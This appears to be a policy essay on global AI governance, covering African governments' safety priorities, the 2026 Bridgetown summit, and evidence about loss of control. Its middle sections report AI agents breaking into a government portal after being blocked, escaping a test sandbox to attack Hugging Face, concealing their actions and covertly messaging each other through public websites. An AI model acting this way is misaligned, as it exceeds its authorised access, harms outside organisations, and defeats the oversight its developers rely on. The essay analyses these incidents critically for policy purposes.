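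There is less evidence for the claim about consent. Some safety rules need officials in many countries to do tedious work, such as collecting incident reports or checking that imported chips are still where the buyer said they would be. A government that thinks rich countries wrote the rules to keep it behind has little reason to assign scarce staff to this work. But governments do adopt foreign rules when trade or aid depends on it, as some have done with the EU's AI Act. Such a government is more likely to copy the law and never enforce it than to reject it.

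### What African governments emphasise

If safety is in poorer countries' interest, we might expect their governments to say so. Iluobe and Selvan (2026) checked this for Africa in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*. They read 35 speeches, press releases and public statements issued between 2023 and 2026 by ten governments and the African Union, along with AI strategies and policy frameworks from thirteen countries and the Union. They rated each government on how strongly it presented AI as a means of development and how much attention it gave to safety, which they defined broadly to include ethics and governance.

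They divide safety into two parts. "Proximate" safety concerns the harms of existing systems, such as disinformation, surveillance and biased algorithms. "Structural" safety concerns long-term dangers that no country can handle alone. These dangers include both concentration of power and AI that pursues goals at odds with human welfare.

All fourteen strategies strongly emphasize development. Attention to safety varies much more and is low in six of them. When governments discuss safety, they nearly always mean the proximate kind. Kenya's strategy discusses data colonialism and the power of platforms, and Nigeria's has a formal system for assessing risks, but structural dangers get little attention in any of the strategies.

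The ratings for the governments that appear in both sets of documents show a further pattern.

| Government | Safety in strategy | Safety in speeches and statements |
|---|---|---|
| Morocco | High | High |
| Nigeria | High | Medium |
| Kenya | Medium-high | Medium-high |
| African Union | Medium-high | Medium-high |
| Ghana | Medium-high | Medium |
| Rwanda | Medium-high | Medium |
| Ethiopia | Medium-high | Low |
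| South Africa | Medium | Medium-high |
| Zambia | Low | Low |
| Côte d'Ivoire | Low | Low |

In four of the ten cases, safety gets less attention in speeches than in the strategy, and South Africa is the only case where it gets more. Speeches are shorter than strategies, so ministers have to leave things out. The gap might mean that development pushes safety aside when time is short, but it might also mean that ministers were talking to investors. We can't tell which from the table, because it covers so few cases and its ratings depend on two readers' judgement.

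One explanation is that governments fund necessities such as electricity and clinics before AI safety. Iluobe and Selvan think this is only partly right, because some of the harms have already occurred. For example, altered audio clips helped inflame ethnic tensions during Kenya's 2022 election, and OpenAI has reported attempts to use generative AI to influence a presidential election in Ghana. Iluobe and Selvan also suspect that large technology firms influence which issues governments prioritize.

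These findings are awkward for the joint position. Poorer countries may well have an interest in preventing loss of control, but most African governments have not made it a priority, and there is little evidence that they want it on the agenda. They also say little about concentration of power, so that concern is not crowding out loss of control. However, public statements are an imperfect guide to what officials do, and the sample leaves out some documents because of language.

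### Agreeing on a rule for different reasons

Governments don't need the same priorities to support the same rule. In 2021, the AI policy researchers Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas recommended an "incompletely theorized agreement" between AI researchers working on present harms and those working on long-term dangers. In such an agreement, a term they took from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, the parties agree on what to do but leave open why it is right. For example, two people can both vote to protect an endangered frog, even if one values nature for its own sake and the other hopes to find a medicine in the frog's skin.

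Incident reporting suits this approach. Suppose states negotiate a rule requiring companies to report any serious AI incident to each government whose people it affects. A safety researcher supports the rule because small failures may give early warning of loss of control. The island's finance minister supports it because a report is evidence for a compensation claim. Its foreign minister wants the information as a right, not a favour. Even a government that opposes global regulation could accept the rule, since it gives no international body power over a model.

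The different reasons start to matter when someone has to define "serious". Suppose the first draft covers only incidents that cause at least $10 million in damage. An agent that tries to copy itself to an outside server and fails does no damage, so the researcher would never hear about it. The late wages and pensions on the island affected much of the population but might cost people only $4 million, so they wouldn't count either. The researcher asks the negotiators to add any attempt to evade human oversight, and the finance minister asks them to add any failure that interrupts an essential service across a whole country. Neither has a reason to object to the other's addition, so the rule can include both.

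Liability is harder. People report mistakes more freely when the report can't be used to punish them, which is why American pilots who report their own errors to NASA get some protection from penalties. The researcher would give AI companies similar protection because she wants to know what went wrong, but the finance minister would then lose his evidence. One compromise is to protect reports of near misses, which leave nobody to compensate, and let victims use reports of actual harm. That would give companies a reason to hide the worst cases, so the rule would also need heavy penalties for failing to report.

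An agreement like this can also weaken when one party no longer has a reason to support it. If a new fund compensated victims regardless of who was at fault, the finance minister would have less use for the reports and might stop paying the people who collect them. The researcher would still need the reports but would no longer have the minister's support.

### The Bridgetown summit

The United Nations and Barbados tried to put both concerns on one agenda at the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety on 23 November 2026. More than 250 people from governments, companies, safety institutes, universities and civil groups took part, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. The UN had expected about 150.

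As background, Gill told the journalist Mark Leon Goldberg that AI models had hacked into websites and taken actions that did not match the goals people had given them, and that governments were increasingly worried. Barbados was a suitable host because it has long argued, notably about climate change, that the countries most exposed to a global problem should help decide the response. Gill also wanted to widen a debate that usually centres on the countries with the most advanced systems. He said that AI can be dangerous wherever people use it without adequate safeguards or knowledge of local conditions, not only in a few American and Chinese labs.

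The organisers planned two roundtables. The first was about managing risk, including evaluating models, learning from incidents, preparing for emergencies and building national expertise. The second was about access, inclusion, and the representation of languages and cultures. At a roundtable called "AI for Humanity", a minister from the United Arab Emirates described an AI model for the Emirati dialect, according to WAM's *Noura Al Kaabi participates in Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026).

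The two concerns may overlap most in language. The UN's scientific panel has published a brief on the value of countries testing AI in their own languages. Poor performance in a language is unfair to the people who speak it. allAfrica reports that models can also be less safe in such languages, which could endanger other people too. If a model refuses to help with a cyberattack in English but agrees in another language, a criminal anywhere can translate the request into that language.

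#### The proposed framework

Guterres promoted a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework at the summit. allAfrica lists six parts: shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear safeguards and standards, basic transparency, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and support so that every country can put the rest into practice. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he asked governments to begin discussions and to develop the framework within a year. He also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses.

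Countries would use the framework to build their own safety systems, and could choose different rules. "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation," Gill said before the summit, as quoted by Global Issues. Countries would share terms and ways of evaluating models, so a regulator in Nairobi could understand a test result from Oslo. Gill told Goldberg that the framework could also help countries decide how to handle the remaining risks, for example through insurance.

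This design avoids much of the American objection to global governance, since each government would still make its own law. But it leaves a large gap, because independent overseers can do little without access to the advanced models, and a voluntary framework can't make a company in California give them access. The United States or China would have to require it.

#### Liability and an off switch

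Mottley, the Barbadian prime minister, argued that safety and inclusion are inseparable, because a country that can't understand and regulate AI can't protect its people. She demanded liability and an off switch while answering questions in a public conversation with Guterres, according to allAfrica.

The two demands deal with different dangers. An off switch would let Barbados stop a system it had bought, but would do nothing about an agent that attacked from abroad, where liability would matter more. A switch is also of limited use to a country that depends on the system. In the island example, staff shut their agent off, and people still waited nine days for their money. Barbados would also need a backup system, or it might be afraid to use the switch.

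None of the framework's six parts mentions compensation. The off switch might count as a safeguard, but Guterres does not call it one. A government could therefore adopt all six parts and still not provide the safeguards or compensation Mottley wanted.

#### What the summit did not agree

The summit issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which Berliner Zeitung describes as a political appeal by the hosts without firm funding. The UN never planned a negotiated outcome. The appeal urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. It is still unclear which governments will formally support it, and there is no sign of commitments from the United States or China. The United States had planned to send a senior diplomat, and the UN expected Chinese experts to attend.

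The organisers left out military AI, but Guterres repeated his call for a ban on autonomous weapons and warned that the ability to turn AI into a weapon lies with two countries and a limited number of companies. Separate talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons had just been extended to 2028.

Participants left the summit with different accounts of what mattered. Finland's minister, Lulu Ranne, said it had heeded a Finnish and Norwegian call for control of frontier AI models, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric and well-governed development*. Thirty-two states and the European Commission had signed that call by 20 November. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said that AI was in some ways moving faster than safety but that it needed to spread more quickly, especially in the Global South. Macron wanted companies to accept the principles of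 his Paris Call for AI Security before they could sell in a market, a condition that the European Union is big enough to impose but Barbados is not.

In Stix and Maas's proposal, an incompletely theorized agreement is one in which people commit to the same action for different reasons. Supporters could describe Bridgetown this way, but people there mostly supported different actions at the same event, which is much easier because nobody has to give anything up.

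The coming year will be a better test. According to Gill, governments can take the ideas further at the second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027, a Swiss AI summit in June and the G20 summit in Manchester in December. Guterres's deadline falls just before the G20 summit, but he leaves office at the end of 2026, so his successor will have to persuade governments to meet it.

### Does one concern displace the other?

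Critics of the "safety" agenda have long said that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does now. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in PNAS in 2025. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. They then reported how much various dangers worried them.

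Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias. In general, participants worried much more about these immediate harms than about existential ones. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument, which is that frightening stories about the future make people forget present harms.

The study is less informative about international rules. Participants could say they were very worried about every danger, because they did not have to choose between them. An experiment that gave them $100 to divide among the dangers might have had a different result. They also read only a few headlines, while the public has had years of news coverage. The present harms in the study were mostly the kind that people in rich countries notice at home, so it may provide little evidence about whether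 fear of rogue AI makes them forget that Ghana has no say over a standard.

Speeches at the UN General Assembly are closer to diplomacy. The Center on International Cooperation counted 128 speeches that mentioned AI in the September 2026 debate. Gill says 135 countries mentioned it in 2026, compared with nearly 50 in 2025 and three in 2017. The sources don't explain why the two 2026 counts differ. Global Issues ties the 135 to the Assembly's whole high-level week, which includes other meetings, so Gill may have counted more than the speeches in the main debate. Global Issues also describes the 135 as leaders who raised concerns about AI, whereas Gill told Goldberg that the countries had mentioned AI, "including its risks". A leader who only praised AI might therefore be in one count and not the other.

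On either count, at least about two-thirds of countries mentioned AI, and interest grew sharply within a year, which suggests that total attention to AI is not fixed. Leaders still talked about equitable access after a year of alarming incidents. But counting mentions gives one sentence on access the same weight as five minutes on loss of control. The Assembly also asks leaders to keep their speeches to about 15 minutes, so the extra time for AI probably came from some other subject, perhaps one that matters more to a poor country.

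Neither the experiments nor the speech counts measure how negotiators spend their time. Suppose a small foreign ministry has 200 working days a year for AI talks, and that safety and access would each take 120. The ministry would be 40 days short, however concerned its minister is about both. If 40 days of work serve both, such as learning to test foreign models in the local language, the total falls to 200 and the ministry can manage. Much of the work on incident reporting and local testing serves both. Finance for data centres and limits on training runs share very little work, so a ministry that had to negotiate both would probably have to neglect one.

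Budgets could show whether this happens, if governments published what they spend on each kind of work. Successive drafts of an agreement would be even more useful, because they would show whether clauses on access disappear as clauses on testing get longer. The Bridgetown summit produced no negotiated text to compare. If governments take up Guterres's framework, the part to watch is the sixth and last, the promise of support for every country, because it is the one that costs rich countries money.

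## What the evidence says about loss of control

How much time negotiators should spend on loss of control depends partly on how likely it is. Until 2026, most of the evidence came from laboratory tests in which researchers gave a model incentives to misbehave and observed whether it did. Critics could object that such contrived tests prove little about ordinary use. Then, between May and July 2026, AI agents entered computer systems that nobody had told them to enter, including one that belonged to a government.

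### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 OpenAI was evaluating an internal model that lacked the usual safeguards of its public models. The model was asked to find how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. When it had trouble finding the figure, it took unauthorised steps to get it, according to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026).

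Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. The model first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The portal blocked some of its requests, so the model broke in and read internal files and unpublished statistics.

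The portal holds only totals, not individual claims or medical histories, and OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen patient records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor" (Information Age, *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). He also said that the model's dealings with three other agencies had been "entirely normal", which is hard to reconcile with its failed attempt to access the Institute's data. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, saw "a significant escalation in seriousness" over earlier incidents (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*).

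Marles and Chiodo can both be right. The harm was small mainly because of what the portal contained, and there is no evidence in the published accounts that the model chose it for that reason. An agent that keeps trying after being denied access to a statistics site might do the same with a site that holds patient files.

The breach happened on 19 June, Australian time, and set off no alarm in the Australian government's own systems. OpenAI found it during a review of billions of test and training runs, which it began after the attack on Hugging Face, and had a record of it by 12 August. It told Services Australia on 10 September, in an email to an address where members of the public report security flaws. Staff noticed the email a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived. OpenAI didn't know what its model had done for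 roughly the first 54 of the 83 days between the breach and the email, then knew for about 29 days before telling Australia.

OpenAI said it had spent the extra weeks "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Its first notice was still inaccurate. In that email, OpenAI said there was no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords, but less than three weeks later it said the model had done so. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that it is better to inform people early, even with partial information. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) adds that he supported mandatory reporting of breaches. Such a law would need careful drafting, because the $10 million damage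 threshold in the earlier example of a reporting rule would probably have excluded this breach.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face during a security test. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased experimental model, and OpenAI had confined them to an environment cut off from the wider internet. Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* describes how they got out, went online and tried to hack Hugging Face's infrastructure. They also reached customers' systems on other AI infrastructure services, and ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) notes that more organisations were affected than OpenAI first reported. The damage was still slight, as Amodei concedes.

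How OpenAI found out is more worrying than the damage. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), an OpenAI security engineer told a conference in August that models had broken out of testing twice, and that staff learned of the second escape only when Hugging Face announced that unknown AI models had hacked it. This happened even though OpenAI runs some of the best-funded AI monitoring in the world.

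Later that month OpenAI published a fuller account. During internal tests, agents had broken into the company's own systems, tampered with some of them and worked together, and some agents had tried to conceal what they were doing (Insurance Journal, *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI*, 2026). Two independent research firms published technical reports on the Hugging Face attack the same day, so outsiders don't have to rely entirely on OpenAI's word (Forlini, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026).

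Concealment matters more for loss of control than hacking does, because the people in charge of an AI agent need to see what it does in order to correct it. An agent in a security test has learned to break into systems, so if it breaks into one outside the test, it may just be doing its job in the wrong place.

### Other cases, and who reports them

One case came to light only because outsiders investigated. From mid-May, OpenAI's agents filled a German wiki for software developers with messages, though the harm was limited to spam. Researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts on the wiki, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* explains that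 the agents were supposed to be completing an evaluation, but used sites like this one to communicate with each other against their instructions.

OpenAI had known about the wiki for weeks. It told reporters it had not disclosed the case because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared", according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. That is a poor reason, because whether a fault keeps recurring is one of the main things an outsider would want to know. Within days, researchers had traced the agents to at least 12 more websites, according to Nolan's *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (2026). By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

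Anthropic also disclosed three cases in which its models hacked outside companies, and Meta disclosed one. Both companies traced the cases to a contractor, Irregular, which had mistakenly given models access to the internet during tests. The cases are weaker evidence of escape because the models already had internet access, but that access doesn't explain why they broke into other companies' computers.

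These disclosures can't show which company's models behave worst. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue compiled by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, leaves out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. Of the 24 incidents it took from public sources, 21 came from Anthropic's published reports on its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic's models may well be no worse than anyone else's. The company may just report more incidents, and a developer that published nothing would add none to this count.

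### What the scientific reviews conclude

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* came out in February, before these incidents. It concluded that AI systems did not yet have the abilities that a loss of control would require, but were improving at relevant ones, such as working without help. It also found that models had become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so a good test result is now less reassuring. Experts disagreed widely about how likely loss of control is, and the report did not give an estimate.

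The review's three conditions for loss of control are ability, tendency and opportunity. The incidents are good evidence of a tendency to get around restrictions when a task is hard. They also show that opportunities are common, since an agent with internet access can reach many old and poorly defended systems, such as Australia's portal. They are much weaker evidence of ability. Kwon described the Australian breaches as "not super sophisticated". He had an obvious interest in playing them down, but getting into an outdated statistics site does take far less ability than defeating a determined effort to regain control.

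The UN scientific panel's July 2026 report identified a different gap. There is no agreed scale for measuring how close today's systems are to being uncontrollable, because developers set their own capability thresholds. Bengio is right that science cannot rule out a catastrophe, but this is not an estimate of how great the danger is. Science can't rule out a given aeroplane crashing either, but aviation has decades of crash statistics, so regulators know roughly how much risk they are accepting.

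Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, thinks the incidents are a serious warning. He told Scientific American that similar behaviour at several developers suggests a problem that is hard to fix, not one specific to a single company's training, because the companies have "multibillion-dollar incentives" to get rid of it and still can't. He also said that the science is too immature to show whether such behaviour is inevitable. His argument about incentives is persuasive but incomplete. The companies have had only a few months to respond to these failures, and they also have large incentives to train agents that keep trying when a task gets difficult. That persistence may have led the model into the Medicare portal.

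### What 272 experts estimated

If nobody can calculate the risk, asking people who study it may be the next best option. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study led from MIT and the University of Queensland, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025.

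For each risk, every expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of possible harm by 2030: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. For physical harm, "substantial" meant 1 to 99 casualties and "severe" meant up to a million deaths. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a comparable harm that is hard to count, such as "Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". Experts did this twice, first assuming that governments and organisations would carry on as they were, and then assuming that they would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address risks from AI".

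The table shows the average chance of catastrophe for the risks closest to the concerns at issue here.

| Risk, as the experts saw it | If nothing changes | With pragmatic efforts | Experts claiming relevant knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values | About 17% | 9% | 125 |
| Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits | 18% | 11% | 80 |
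| Increased inequality and decline in employment quality | Over 10% | 11% | 66 |

On these figures, experts who know about concentrated power are about as worried as experts who know about AI with goals of its own. The difference between 17% and 18% is not meaningful, since the 95% interval for the power figure alone runs from about 12% to 25%. When all the experts picked the three risks that concerned them most, 23.5% chose power centralization, placing it second, behind weapons and cyberattacks. AI pursuing its own goals was not among the top five.

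That doesn't clearly favour putting power first, because the study's categories don't fit the dispute very well. Its power centralization category combines a few people gaining control with the unfair sharing of benefits, and those call for different remedies. Loss of control is also spread across several categories. One of these, "dangerous capabilities", covers mass harm from misuse, misaligned AI or plain failure, and it had the highest chance of catastrophe, at 21.5%. Some of that figure belongs to loss of control, but nobody can say how much.

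The threshold for catastrophe is also lower than it sounds. If a misaligned system shut down card payments across several rich countries for two weeks, the losses might pass $100 billion. This would count as a catastrophe under the study's definition, even if engineers then restored the service and people regained control. The 17% therefore includes disasters that people recover from, not only the permanent loss of control that most worries those who put this danger first.

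#### Who the experts were

Saeri and colleagues recruited experts by emailing people from a database of authors, conference attendees and referrals, asking participants to suggest colleagues, using professional networks, and letting people nominate themselves through a public form. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Of the 826 people invited by email or on a colleague's suggestion, 163 completed the survey.

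This method tends to attract people who are already worried, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. Experts also rated only the risks they said they knew about, and people who have studied a danger for years seldom consider it trivial. Earlier research found that specialists often give much higher odds of extreme outcomes than forecasters with a good record. Forecasting tournaments have put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%, but one of them counted an event as a catastrophe only if it killed at least 800 million people, so the numbers aren't directly comparable.

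The sample is also weak on unequal benefits, the issue that most divides countries. Among participants with a recorded region, 79% came from Europe or North America, while only three people came from Latin America and the Caribbean and two from Africa. The answers on this issue therefore mostly reflect the views of people in countries that expect to benefit.

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, points out that most systems for managing risk would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. This conclusion is more robust than the ranking. Even if every figure were ten times too high, the chance of a catastrophe from AI with its own goals would still be more than 1% over five years, a level of risk few regulators would accept for a dam.

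The figures also bear on how much of each harm rules could remove, which is the test for ranking dangers. When experts assumed pragmatic efforts, the estimate for AI with its own goals fell by nearly half and the estimate for unequal power by about two-fifths. One participant explained that the organisations building AI are often best placed to capture its benefits, so technical fixes do little about unequal power. The difference is small, though, and each expert was free to imagine different efforts. The experts were not asked which efforts would have to be international.

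All the survey answers predate the incidents of 2026. One participant doubted that any AI tool was yet advanced enough to form its own goals. A new round might well produce higher numbers, but that would also show how easily a few months of headlines can change expert opinion.

### From a break-in to a catastrophe

For something like the Medicare breach to end in a permanent loss of control, the system would have to keep pursuing an aim after its task was over. The Medicare agent was looking for a statistic, and there is no sign that it had any further use for the portal. The system would also have to stay hidden, find computing power that its developer couldn't switch off, resist people's attempts to stop it, and do damage from which people couldn't recover.

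Of these steps, the evidence is strongest for staying hidden, since agents tried to conceal their actions and OpenAI missed some of them for weeks. On computing power, the agents in the July attack reached other companies' infrastructure, but getting into a system is much easier than running a large model there without the owner noticing the added cost. The incidents barely tested whether an agent could resist people trying to stop it. In the Medicare case, nobody tried because nobody knew about the incident until it was over. None of the recorded incidents came close to causing damage that people couldn't repair.

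The chance that all five steps happen depends heavily on whether they are independent, and they probably aren't, because a system clever enough to stay hidden is more likely to be clever enough for the rest. If each step had an even chance and the steps were independent, all five would happen about 3% of the time. Suppose instead that there is a 50% chance of AI becoming so capable that each step is 90% likely, and that otherwise each step is only 10% likely. Each step still has an even chance overall, but the chance of all five is now about 30%. These numbers are invented, and we can't tell from the incidents which calculation is closer to the truth.

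The agents did little damage, though this partly reflects what they happened to find. Some tests were badly set up, and the Medicare model lacked normal safeguards, which are fair reasons for scepticism about the danger. OpenAI has since added network restrictions and monitoring, and these may be enough. Such behaviour is rare, but if one run in a billion ends in a break-in, a company that does several billion runs should still expect several break-ins. Nobody could correct a permanent loss of control afterwards, so the fact that none has happened yet is only weak reassurance.

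People who confidently predict catastrophe have the opposite problem. They can show that agents break rules to finish a task, but they have to assume that this tendency will grow into a lasting effort to resist human control as models improve. It might, but it might also be a side effect of rewarding agents for results, which developers could reduce by changing what they reward. The concealment makes the first possibility harder to rule out, but hiding a shortcut to pass a test still falls short of hiding something to survive.

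OpenAI is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, which could reduce some of this uncertainty fairly soon. Most of the cases it has published come from May and June 2026, either because newer models behave worse or because the company looked hardest at those months. If an equally careful search finds few break-ins in the earlier tests, the problem is probably growing with the models' abilities. If it finds just as many, agents were doing this for months before anyone noticed, which would be evidence of poor monitoring more than of a problem with the newest models.

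## What the evidence says about the gap between countries

Some countries clearly have far more AI than others, but the size of the gap depends on whether one counts chips, models, users, languages or people who can respond when a system fails. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) has recent figures on most of these. The gap in everyday use is smaller than the enormous gap in ownership, at least for middle-income countries. It is much less clear whether AI will leave poor countries further behind in income.

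### Computing power and models

The World Bank expects five American companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) to make about $775 billion in capital investments in 2026, more than Argentina's economy produced in 2025. In Africa, Cassava Technologies and Nvidia have a $700 million deal to install 12,000 graphics processors in five countries, according to Bizcommunity's *AI could lift sub-Saharan Africa economy 4% if power, internet improve*. That is less than a thousandth of the five companies' expected investment in 2026.

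Africa has almost a fifth of the world's people and about 160 data centres, nearly half of them in South Africa, Nigeria and Kenya. Bizcommunity reports that these are 5.5% of the world's data centres, while Down To Earth's *AI can lift sub-Saharan Africa’s GDP by 4% if key barriers addressed* (2026) reports that they have 5.5% of global capacity. Data centres vary greatly in size, and the hardware in one American supercomputer, xAI's Colossus, cost over $7 billion. If 5.5% is a share of buildings, Africa's share of AI computing power is probably much lower.

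The location of a data centre is also a poor guide to who owns it. Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 have announced a $1 billion data centre campus in Kenya, which would add to the computing power in the country but not necessarily to the computing power Kenyans control.

Model building is similarly lopsided. The research group Epoch AI keeps a database of models and counts a model as frontier if, at its release, its training had used more computing power than all but nine earlier models at most. American organisations built half of all the models in the database and about 71% of the frontier ones, while Chinese organisations built 24% and about 5%. Everyone outside the top ten economies built 7% of all the models. Because the database includes older models, these figures probably understate China's current position.

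### Who uses AI

By April 2025, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries were using ChatGPT, compared with 5.8% in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income countries, according to the World Bank. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) reports that only 27% of people in low-income countries are online, so only about one person in 500 there was using ChatGPT. The ChatGPT estimates come from website traffic, which misses many users in China, and use has grown since.

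Even so, more than half the users of ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini in 2025 were in developing countries, where over 80% of the world's people live. AI has also spread unusually fast. Poorer countries adopted the steam engine about 80 years after richer ones, and computers about 20 years after, but within six months of ChatGPT's launch, half its traffic came from middle-income countries.

Having fewer office jobs explains only a small part of why poorer countries use AI less. An internet user in a high-income country is 36 times as likely to use ChatGPT as one in a low-income country, while the share of jobs that AI could affect is only about three times as high.

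Among businesses, the gap is proportionally wider for more advanced uses of AI. In a 2026 World Bank survey of firms in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand, about 20% used AI chatbots, compared with 34% in the United States. For AI agents and automated workflows, the figures were 10% and 24%. The survey left out informal firms and those with fewer than five workers, which employ much of the population in poorer countries, so the full gap is probably larger.

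### How well models work in other languages

On tests of comprehension, mathematics and general knowledge, language models scored an average of about 45 percentage points lower in 16 African languages than in English and French. A model that answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly in English might answer 35 correctly in one of these languages. The World Bank, which cites this gap, does not say which models were tested, and newer ones may do better. It also cites a finding that ChatGPT recognised only 10–20% of sentences in Hausa, which 94 million people speak in Nigeria.

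The cause is the amount of digital text, not the number of speakers. Hausa has far more speakers than Finnish or Swedish but much less text for a model to learn from, and dialects have even less. In one study, a leading model's accuracy fell from 94% to about 65% when researchers replaced a single key term in formal Arabic sentences with its Egyptian equivalent.

Language can affect the price too. Models process text in fragments called tokens, and developers often charge by the token. A model trained on Latin scripts tends to break other scripts into many more fragments, so the same sentence can cost more in those scripts.

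Better translation would not fix every problem. A medical tool in Nigeria recommended far too many laboratory tests because it was trained on data from high-income countries, where doctors order more of them.

### Who can test systems and respond to incidents

The figures that Gill, the UN's technology envoy, gave for incident response teams in rich and poor countries are less comparable than they sound. The World Bank, which supplied them, counts more than 500 teams in high-income countries. For low-income countries, it counts the countries that have a team in the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, an international association, of which there are six. A low-income country might also have a team that has never joined the association.

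The corrected comparison is still worrying because about 19 of the 25 low-income countries have no team in the main network through which responders warn one another. An attack can do great damage even in a richer country. Costa Rica declared a national emergency in 2022 because of ransomware, which locks up data until the victim pays.

These teams deal with computer security, and few of them could work out why an AI agent misread an instruction. There is less evidence on who can do that. The UN's scientific panel judged that most countries lack the expertise to assess frontier models, but this judgement is not a count of laboratories or staff.

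Countries also differ in how well they can respond to false information made with AI. Africa had 66 active fact-checking organisations in 2025, or one for every 23 million people. Europe had 139, or one for every 5 million.

### How AI could narrow the gap

Training a doctor takes almost a decade. If software can do part of a doctor's work, a country may be able to offer more care long before it has enough doctors. In Bangladesh, AI-assisted imaging raised the number of patients screened each day for an eye complication of diabetes by nearly 40%. In Ghana, pupils who spent two half-hours a week with a text-message mathematics tutor gained nearly a year of learning over eight months, at a cost of about $5 per pupil.

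Economists have reason to expect larger gains from AI where skills are scarcest. A tool that does the work of ten radiologists adds little in a country that has thousands, but it could double the supply in a country with ten. This gives poorer countries a chance to catch up if such tools work there.

AI has also become much cheaper to use. The price of processing a million tokens with a model as good as the one behind the first ChatGPT fell from about $20 in late 2022 to $0.07 by late 2024. Open-weight models let a local company adapt a system without paying the billions it took to build.

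That advantage may shrink. The share of notable new models that are open fell from 56% in 2020 to about 40% in 2025. Meta, which had published several strong open models, released its recent Muse Spark as a closed one. Nobody can withdraw the models already published, but they will become outdated. An old model may be good enough to tutor children in fractions, but a bank that uses one to detect fraud could fall behind the criminals.

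In Kenya, an AI adviser for small businesses improved results for firms that were already doing well and worsened them for struggling firms. The weaker firms tended to follow generic advice that did not suit them, while the stronger ones asked better questions. If the same pattern holds across countries, those with good schools and managers will gain the most from the same chatbot.

### How AI could widen the gap

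Generative AI could automate about 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries, compared with 14.2% in high-income countries. But some of the jobs at risk in poorer countries matter a great deal for growth. In Kenya, finance, information technology and professional services accounted for 2% of jobs but 19% of growth between 2006 and 2019.

Losing export jobs to automation is especially harmful to a country because the savings go abroad. Suppose a clerk in Nairobi earns $5,000 a year, and software can do the work for $2,000. If a Kenyan firm employs the clerk, it saves $3,000 and the clerk loses $5,000, so Kenya is $2,000 worse off until the clerk finds other work. A new job that pays more than $2,000 would put the country ahead. If the employer is in London, the $3,000 saving stays in Britain and Kenya loses the full $5,000.

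There is some evidence that AI is reducing jobs in developing countries. One large freelance platform reported that jobs outsourced to developing countries fell by 39% in 2025. In South Asia, job listings fell by about 20% in the white-collar occupations that AI can most easily replace, and hiring slowed most at firms with foreign connections. But other studies find that AI has no effect on outsourcing, or increases it by making the foreign workers more productive. Across low- and middle-income countries, the World Bank found a fall in job postings after ChatGPT's release that was too small to distinguish from chance.

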